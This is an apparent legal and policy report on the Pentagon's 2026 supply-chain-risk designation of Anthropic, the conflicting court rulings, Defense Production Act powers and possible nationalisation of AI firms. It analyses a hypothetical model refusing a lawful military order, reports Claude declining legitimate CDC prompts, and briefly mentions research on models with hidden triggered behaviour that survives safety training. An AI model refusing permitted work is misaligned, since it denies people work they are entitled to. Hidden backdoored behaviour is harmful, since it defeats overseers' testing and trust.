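Section 3252 grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 that global supply chains for information technology left military networks open to attack, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it or "otherwise subvert" it in order to spy on or impair it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying the law described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

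Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and uses broader words. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny, disrupt or manipulate its function. The two laws also differ in procedure and reach:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
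| Broadest description of the act | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Products | Information technology for national-security systems, such as weapons, intelligence and military command | Information technology and telecommunications more generally |
| Who can use the power | The Pentagon's leaders | The head of any federal executive agency |
| Notice to the supplier | The law does not require it in advance | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency can postpone in an urgent case |
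| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Court review | Ordinary federal courts, with a disputed limit on what they can review | Only the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |

A disputed sentence in § 3252 bars federal courts from reviewing some actions. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, the sentence may protect only decisions to withhold information and cannot protect actions the law never authorised. Judge Lin reviewed the designation.

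### How a designation differs from other ways to drop a supplier

The Pentagon can let a contract expire without finding any security risk, but other contractors could still build the former supplier's product into something they sell to the military. To stop that, the Pentagon can write a ban into its contracts. It can also use debarment, the usual way to exclude a company from federal work. Debarment normally requires misconduct such as fraud, and the company gets notice and a chance to respond. A supply-chain designation reaches subcontracts more quickly than these measures, but it also publicly labels the company a danger to national security.

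Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes § 4713 as rarely used. The best-known exclusions of technology suppliers relied on other laws and targeted foreign companies. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, partly because Russian law could force the company to help Russian intelligence. Congress then banned the software throughout the federal government. In 2018 Congress barred agencies from buying certain equipment made by Huawei, and from contracting with firms that rely on that equipment in their own systems.

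The Huawei ban is in one respect broader than the formal designations of Anthropic, because it can cover equipment that a contractor does not use for government work. But Congress passed the Huawei and Kaspersky bans because it worried that a foreign government could secretly exploit the products. Anthropic is an American company, and its dispute with the Pentagon began over limits it had stated openly in its contracts.

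### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

Until 2026 the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the company received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help the department adopt AI.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for commercial customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic relied on the contract to enforce these limits because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to stop a forbidden use.

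In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated.

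On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. Amodei defended the limits publicly, in an essay that month and in a *New York Times* interview in February. The private talks remained respectful, Judge Lin found, but two episodes later became part of the Pentagon's case:

- Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said that at a meeting in December Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.
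- An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January and the contractor as the software company Palantir. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Hegseth said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

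Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. About an hour later Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Anthropic received its notices on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Judge Lin dates that order to 5 March and the appeals court to 6 March; either date puts the deadline at the beginning of September.

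### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws require challenges to be filed in different courts. In San Francisco it challenged the § 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement. Judge Lin blocked all three with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude by lawful means. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim and repeated that the Pentagon could lawfully stop using Claude.

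To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without them, not just that it could have. Judge Lin relied on officials' words. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had increased when the company began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". By contrast, the two limits had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

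She also found the stated reasons unconvincing:

- The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. By late March the government had stopped relying on that danger and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a change in a future version.
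- The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The remaining difference, she wrote, was the Pentagon's claim that it could not trust the company.
- Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he declared it a threat. In April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

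Judge Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts by an adversary, so it does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures.

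Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority. But Judge Lin found that agencies had acted unlawfully in carrying out his order, because the order was retaliatory and the government had given Anthropic no notice or chance to respond.

### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the § 4713 designation while it considered the case, so the designation stayed in force. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a military conflict, according to the order quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

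The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The majority's main step was to read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case.

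On that reading, a company that trains a model not to do certain things is manipulating it to deny a function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company's conduct decides whether it meets the definition, whatever its reasons.

Anthropic said it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon will need new versions because it cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". The court therefore did not need to find that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use.

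The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments as well:

- *Less intrusive measures.* Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and cost of examining how each contractor used Claude.
- *Notice.* Any failure to give Anthropic advance notice was harmless, because the company later saw the Pentagon's evidence and responded, and Hegseth denied its request for reconsideration on 3 June.
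- *Free speech.* Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but the Pentagon acted because the company refused a contract term.

#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". According to the passages that CCIA quotes, she read the word to cover "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She concluded that Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

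Henderson also warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary mistakenly says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply-chain risk, when she argued the opposite.

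#### Where the rulings conflict

The statutory rulings are compatible because § 3252 uses "adversary" and "subvert", which are narrower than the other statute's "any person" and "manipulate". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of § 3252. On free speech, however, the two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted, though they looked at largely the same events.

There is evidence for both views. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth privately made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted the contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But Anthropic had been arguing its case in public since January, and Michael's memo listed the publicity as a reason the risk had grown. A refused contract term is also a better explanation for the Pentagon no longer buying Claude than for Hegseth trying to stop every military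 contractor from doing any business with the company. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the § 4713 designation, which may partly explain the difference.

The courts also treated urgency differently. Judge Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision of 18 August about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. The D.C. Circuit held there that the government should normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before applying such a label. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. That urgency is hard to reconcile with the six-month phase-out and Michael's email, although officials could reasonably want to stop new uses at once and remove old ones gradually.

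#### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth did not give the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Judge Lin's decision and earlier precedents. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

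The request for a full-court rehearing was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Full-court rehearings are rare, so three examples are limited evidence. Even if the court agrees to rehear the case, the designation will stay in force unless the judges also suspend it. The government separately appealed Judge Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

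### What the label bars and what it leaves open

Hegseth's first announcement was by far the broadest version of the exclusion. It said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon and Google, which both do business with the Pentagon, to choose between their military work and supplying Anthropic with computing power.

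Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised that ban. They said the § 3252 designation excluded Anthropic only as a contractor or subcontractor on purchases for national-security systems. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that, according to the Justice Department, contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and work for other federal agencies. They could also use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national-security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

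Those assurances concerned the § 3252 designation, which Judge Lin has since set aside. The § 4713 designation still stands. According to Anthropic's petition to the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic, 2026), the notice took effect immediately, lasts until the Secretary changes or withdraws it in writing, and covers the company's current and future products, including through subcontracts. In April the trade publication MeriTalk described the label as blocking contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Contractors therefore cannot assume they may still use Claude as an ordinary coding tool in Pentagon work.

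| Activity | Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Government's account of § 3252 in court | Position after the September ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon buys Claude for a weapons or intelligence system | Barred after a phase-out | Barred | Barred |
| A contractor builds Claude into such a system | Barred | Barred if Anthropic is a subcontractor | Barred |
| A contractor uses Claude to write code for the Pentagon | Barred | Allowed unless the Pentagon separately forbids it | Uncertain |
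| A contractor uses Claude for private customers | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Amazon or Google rents computing power to Anthropic | Barred | Outside the designation | Allowed |
| A civilian agency buys Claude | Not covered, but Trump's order barred it | Outside the designation | Allowed, because Judge Lin blocked Trump's order |

Anthropic can lose more business than the designation legally forbids, because contractors may drop Claude even where the law still allows them to use it. Tracing each use through a large company takes effort, and a mistake could endanger a valuable defence contract. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

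### Claimed and known losses

Anthropic told Judge Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Pentagon agreement could bring in no more than about $100 million a year on average. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the claimed loss is at least 20 times as large:

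$2 billion ÷ $100 million = 20

Most of the claimed loss must therefore come from other customers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions. Judge Lin's ruling describes one partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, that replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. That agency is civilian, so the damage had spread beyond defence.

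Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's account, the designation had already cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The evidence before Judge Lin was a forecast of losses if Trump's order, Hegseth's broad ban and the § 3252 designation all took effect, so it does not establish that Anthropic has lost that much. Her injunction stopped all three measures after less than four weeks. The remaining designation is much narrower than those measures, so it should cost Anthropic much less than forecast unless contractors keep abandoning Claude for work the designation does not cover.

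The government argued that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma and pointed to news reports from April and June about its growing revenue. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already limiting the damage. Revenue growth also does not show how much faster the company would have grown without the dispute. The loss remains unknown, but the public record better supports a figure in the millions of dollars than one in the billions.

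### A loyal supplier whose model refuses a lawful order

Suppose an American company with no foreign ties sells the Pentagon a model that works well for years. A commander then lawfully orders a group of drones to choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike, and the model refuses. The Anthropic dispute did not go this far, because the limits were in the contract and the company could not block a use itself. But models sometimes refuse legitimate government work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests the agency suspected malice.

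Whether the drone company is a supply-chain risk depends on the statute, on which judges are reading it, and on how the refusal came about. No court has decided such a case, but the rulings suggest these answers:

| Cause of the refusal | § 3252, as Judge Lin reads it | § 4713, as the majority reads it | § 4713, as Judge Henderson reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trained the model to refuse and told the Pentagon before the sale | Not a risk | A risk | Not a risk |
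| The company trained the model to refuse and hid it | Probably a risk | A risk | A risk |
| The refusal was an accident of training | Not a risk | Unclear | Not a risk |

The majority defines manipulation as skilful control. Oddly, this definition covers an openly stated limit more easily than an accidental refusal, even though the accident may endanger soldiers more than a refusal the Pentagon knows about, because nobody can plan for it.

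#### The case for military control

Elected leaders and the officers under them, not private companies, answer for how the armed forces act. Commanders also need to know before an operation starts that their equipment will work. Reuters quoted the majority as describing the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Asking a supplier for an exception during a fight, as Michael said Anthropic had proposed, could take too long.

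Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of essential military AI keeping control over its lawful uses. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such control creates.

The technical worry about hidden changes also has some basis. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model can learn to behave well until a particular trigger appears, and that standard safety training may fail to remove this behaviour. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, but no test can cover every situation. A supplier that strongly objects to some missions may therefore deserve closer checks. But the finding applies equally to other companies' models, and the Pentagon never identified any sign that Anthropic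 had tampered with a model.

#### The case for a supplier's right to set terms

The company that trains a model often knows best where the model fails. If the company says the model cannot reliably identify targets, its limit on that use is partly a safety warning. The law may also lag behind the technology, as Amodei argued about surveillance, so "all lawful uses" can include uses that lawmakers never considered.

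The Pentagon has alternatives as well. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one of them. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said at the May hearing that the government could simply not buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs.

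The two limits might also have had little practical effect on the Pentagon. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon could reply that its plans may change in a war, and that Congress and the courts, rather than a vendor, should set the limits.

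#### How far each argument goes

The case for military control gives the Pentagon good reason to reject a supplier's terms, demand full disclosure of what a model will refuse, and buy another model. It gives weaker support for calling an open refusal a security threat. The best additional reason for that label is that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude and still receive it through subcontractors. Judge Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with debarred companies. But those rules exempt ready-made commercial products, which could include Claude, and a company that merely refuses a contract term has probably given no grounds for debarment.

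The Pentagon could still write a specific ban into its contracts. Its own lawyers said it could forbid contractors from using Claude as a coding tool without relying on the § 3252 designation. Changing contracts takes longer than issuing one designation, but the Pentagon had allowed six months for removal anyway.

The majority's reading also covers many companies besides Anthropic. Leading AI developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, and many publish rules on use. If a disclosed restriction on a model's function is enough, many suppliers fit the definition and the Secretary can choose among them. A supplier with doubts about a military use also has less reason to state them before the sale.

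## Powers to compel supply or take control of a firm

In his February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic, Hegseth threatened both to exclude the firm and to compel it to supply the state on terms it had refused. He would have used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to compel supply. According to Lawfare, by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the threat of compulsion in favour of the designation.

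### Whether one product can be both indispensable and dangerous

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other. A designation implies that a product is too dangerous to keep, while a compulsory order implies that it is essential.

Both claims can be true of the same product. An army may depend on a part that only one factory makes while distrusting the factory's owner. But the sensible response is to put inspectors in the factory or find it a new owner, since giving up the part would leave the army worse off. Officials could also have needed Claude at first and planned to replace it later, which would fit the six-month phase-out.

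It is less clear that compulsion would have made Anthropic a safe supplier. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation partly because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training. Under a compulsory order, Anthropic would still have done the training and would have had more reason to resent its customer. On the Pentagon's theory, compulsion would have removed the risk only if the government had also supervised the training.

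### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act has three titles in force, which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) summarises. Title I lets the President require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III lets the President use loans, purchases and subsidies to encourage companies to expand production. Title VII contains the definitions and general provisions, including a power to demand information.

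The most common order under Title I of the Defense Production Act is a priority order, which requires a firm to serve the government before its other customers. Suppose an AI firm has 100,000 chips serving customers, with 95,000 of them busy, and the Pentagon places a priority order that needs 8,000. The firm must use its 5,000 idle chips and take another 3,000 away from other customers. The Pentagon routinely uses such orders, including for software (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*).

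Title I also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War the government used this power to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. The government has rarely used the power since, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

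Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the military cannot otherwise get enough of it without causing serious hardship in that market. An order for one company's model might not require either finding, because it would not control the rest of the market.

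A company that wilfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime. The act's own maximum penalties are a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, so the threat is greater for executives than for the company's finances. A company that obeys owes no damages for breaking other contracts as a result, even if a court later finds the order invalid, but it may still lose customers.

President Biden used the information power in his October 2023 executive order on AI. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of attempts to make the models misbehave in testing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Rozenshtein notes that Republicans had called even this reporting duty "overreach", although it left companies free to decide what to build and whom to sell to.

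### Supplying a model without limits, or retraining it

The legal answer depends on whether the Pentagon wants the same model on different terms or a different model. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth was probably demanding the same model on different terms. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, describe the threat as an attempt to make the company redesign its product's safety architecture. Hegseth's ultimatum concerned contract terms, which supports Rozenshtein's reading. But a model may refuse some requests because of its training, so deleting a contract clause would not guarantee that it does what a commander asks.

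The government can argue that Claude without usage limits is the same product, with the same weights, under a different contract. The allocation power's broad language on conditions supports this argument. Anthropic can answer that the limits are part of the service it sells and that it offers no version without them. The regulations on priority orders help Anthropic somewhat, because they let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or one from a buyer that will not accept its regular terms of sale. However, the Commerce Department can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

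Retraining a model looks much more like making a new product. Some federal agencies hold that the Defense Production Act lets the government force a company to accept orders for things it does not normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court, replies that Congress would have said so clearly if it had intended that. The Supreme Court has also become skeptical when presidents claim vast powers under vague statutes, and it relied on that principle when it struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. However, the government can point to the act's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item.

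Apple's dispute with the FBI is the closest precedent. In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The FBI was relying on a general statute about court orders, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly allows the government to compel companies, so the Pentagon would have a stronger legal case. Forced retraining would also raise the free-speech question of whether a company expresses its own views when it decides how its model should behave, which no court has settled.

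A company that received such an order would probably obey under protest and ask a court to suspend it, which the court can do within days. Still, uncertainty about the government's powers may help it before it issues any order. Baker observes that officials can often get what they want in talks because they might have the power to insist. Anthropic did not yield to this pressure, but other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

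### Renewal and proposed changes

Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress then extended it to January 2026 and again to 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moved the expiry date to 11 December. The President signed the bill on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). A few provisions are permanent, including the protection for companies that comply.

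None of these extensions limited the power to compel. A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would allow Title I orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public-health emergency. It would also renew the act until September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August. In June, Representative Warren Davidson proposed attaching the House bill to the annual defence bill (Davidson 2026, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The new condition would be a modest check on a determined president, because presidents can declare a national emergency without asking Congress.

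Presidents have stretched the Defense Production Act's idea of national defence when spending money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes grants from a $1 billion fund, including $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York and up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the law "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". These grants show how easily officials can describe something as essential to defence, but they are weaker evidence about compulsion, since a company that gets a subsidy has no reason to sue.

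### Shares, vetoes and a cut of sales

The government can also gain influence over a company by owning part of it. In August 2025 Intel, the American chipmaker, agreed to give the government 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each:

433.3 million × $20.47 ≈ $8.9 billion

The government paid for its Intel shares with grants it had already awarded to the company but not yet paid out. The price was below the market price of about $25 a share. The government also received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%, which discourages Intel from selling the factories.

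The government's stake in Intel gives officials little formal control. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, so the company had reasons to agree that were unrelated to its share price.

US Steel gave the government more control without selling it an economic stake. In June 2025, US Steel and Japan's Nippon Steel won approval for Nippon's takeover of US Steel by giving the government a "golden share", which lets the President veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or production abroad. The government could demand this because it can block foreign takeovers on security grounds. An American AI firm would face the same pressure if it sought a foreign buyer.

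The 15% share of Nvidia's and AMD's licensed chip sales to China, and the 25% tariff that followed for the H200, gave the government income but no voting rights in the companies. The government would collect $150 million on $1 billion of sales under the 15% share, and $250 million under the tariff if it applied to the full sale price. Such payments can weaken a security policy because the government earns more when it approves more exports.

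In June 2026, a Senate panel proposed limiting the Pentagon's direct investments in companies and creating a board to oversee them (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

### Nationalisation

Nationalisation goes further than any of these deals, because the state takes over the company whether or not its owners agree. Anthropic published its prospectus for a share sale on 26 October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists possible nationalisation among the political risks. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that the prospectus may leave out the more specific danger that the government could take control for far less than the company is worth.

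The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution lets the government take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, more than the entire US defence budget for 2026. In an ordinary company, the government could save money by taking only 51% of the shares, which for Anthropic would cost about $714 billion. But that would not buy control of Anthropic. The prospectus describes two special shares:

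- The Class T share, which a trust will hold, appoints a majority of the directors.
- The Class F share, which will belong to a company owned by the founders, carries 50.1% of the votes.

All other shares together therefore have at most 49.9% of the votes. If those votes are spread evenly, 51% of the shares would give the government only about a quarter of the total:

0.51 × 49.9% ≈ 25.4%

Porcaro's alternative is for the government to take only the two special shares. Neither has any claim on Anthropic's profits, so a court might set a low price for them. Other investors would sue, but Anthropic has already warned them in its prospectus that the trust may act against their financial interests. They could reply that they accepted the trustees' judgement, not the Defense Secretary's. Porcaro thinks courts might be sceptical of such a novel move, and that engineers might leave.

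#### The steel seizure of 1952

The government needs legal authority to seize a firm, even if it compensates the owners. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and in 1947 it had rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants in labour disputes.

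Courts still use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will. The ruling therefore leaves Congress free to authorise the takeover of an AI firm. It also leaves some doubt about extreme emergencies, because Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, thought a president could act alone in a grave enough crisis if Congress had provided no procedure for it.

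The Defense Production Act once allowed the President to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. An AI firm could cite the expiry as evidence that Congress does not want presidents to seize companies under the act. The government's best existing statute for a seizure may be a section of the 1948 Selective Service Act, which lets the President take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. It covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised for the exclusive use of the armed forces. The government would have to persuade a court that an AI model is an article and that the data centre running it is a plant the firm owns, but AI firms often do not own the data centres they use.

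### Whether more capable models make a takeover likelier

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of its own project to build human-level AI. Porcaro is more cautious and does not expect the government to seize an AI company soon. But it might do so if it came to believe the companies' own warnings. They have told the public for years that their technology is dangerous and that nobody should trust them to control it alone.

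The argument that growing capability leads to state control needs four premises:

1. More capable models matter more to national security.
2. A few firms have models that the government cannot get elsewhere.
3. Contracts, rules and exclusion do not give the government enough control.
4. The government can take over a firm and keep it working.

The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models is good evidence that capable models attract the attention of security officials. But officials concerned about a model can also restrict it or switch it off, as they did then, without wanting to own the company.

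Competition weakens the claim that a firm is irreplaceable, since Chinese developers are only months behind and the Pentagon has other vendors. The claim would be much stronger if one company pulled far ahead, for example by using its own AI to speed up its research.

Milder measures have also worked quite well for the government. Anthropic's commitments after the June order gave officials influence over its releases without the government buying any shares. But those commitments might not hold in a war, or if a company refused a demand that officials considered vital. The dispute over autonomous weapons shows that such refusals happen.

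The hardest part of seizing an AI firm may be keeping it working. The government could take the weights in a day, but it cannot force researchers to stay, and a model loses its lead within months if nobody improves it. The price of taking a firm also rises with its success. Anthropic was worth $380 billion when Hegseth threatened it in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). Its target valuation in November was nearly four times that. Taking only the control shares might avoid that cost, but it would not stop the staff from leaving.

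As models become more capable, governments are therefore more likely to demand early access, priority and vetoes. They are likely to take outright ownership only if one firm has something no other supplier can offer and officials have failed to get it by less drastic means.

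## Supply shortages and restrictions by foreign governments

An AI firm can lose computing power even when no government is targeting it. Since 2023, China has restricted minerals that chipmakers use, a war in the Gulf has shut the world's largest helium plant, and demand for memory chips has exceeded supply. Only the memory shortage has clearly raised AI firms' costs. A long halt to chipmaking in Taiwan would be far more serious, but none has happened.

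### The chokepoint argument

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the best-known account of how states exploit chokepoints. Farrell and Newman argued that global networks tend to form around a few hubs, rather than spreading power among countries as many scholars had expected, because each newcomer gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut adversaries out (the "chokepoint effect").

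One case was SWIFT, the Belgian-based system that banks use to send each other payment messages. American officials obtained SWIFT data after the attacks of September 2001 to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under American and European pressure. To use a hub on its territory in these ways, a state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's owner.

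The United States has both powers over AI chips, even though Taiwan makes most of them. Its export rules on goods made with American technology let it block sales, and the November 2026 rule on remote access pushes suppliers to find out who their customers are. Taiwan has the factories but much less freedom to use them to pressure other countries, because it relies on American military support.

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. By that definition, a state can gain an advantage by threatening to cut off supplies, even if it never does so.

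Physical goods differ from payment messages because buyers can store them and, given time, find or build another source. Suppose a cut-off lasts D months, stocks last S months and a substitute takes T months to arrive. A factory then goes without for about:

min(D, T) − S months

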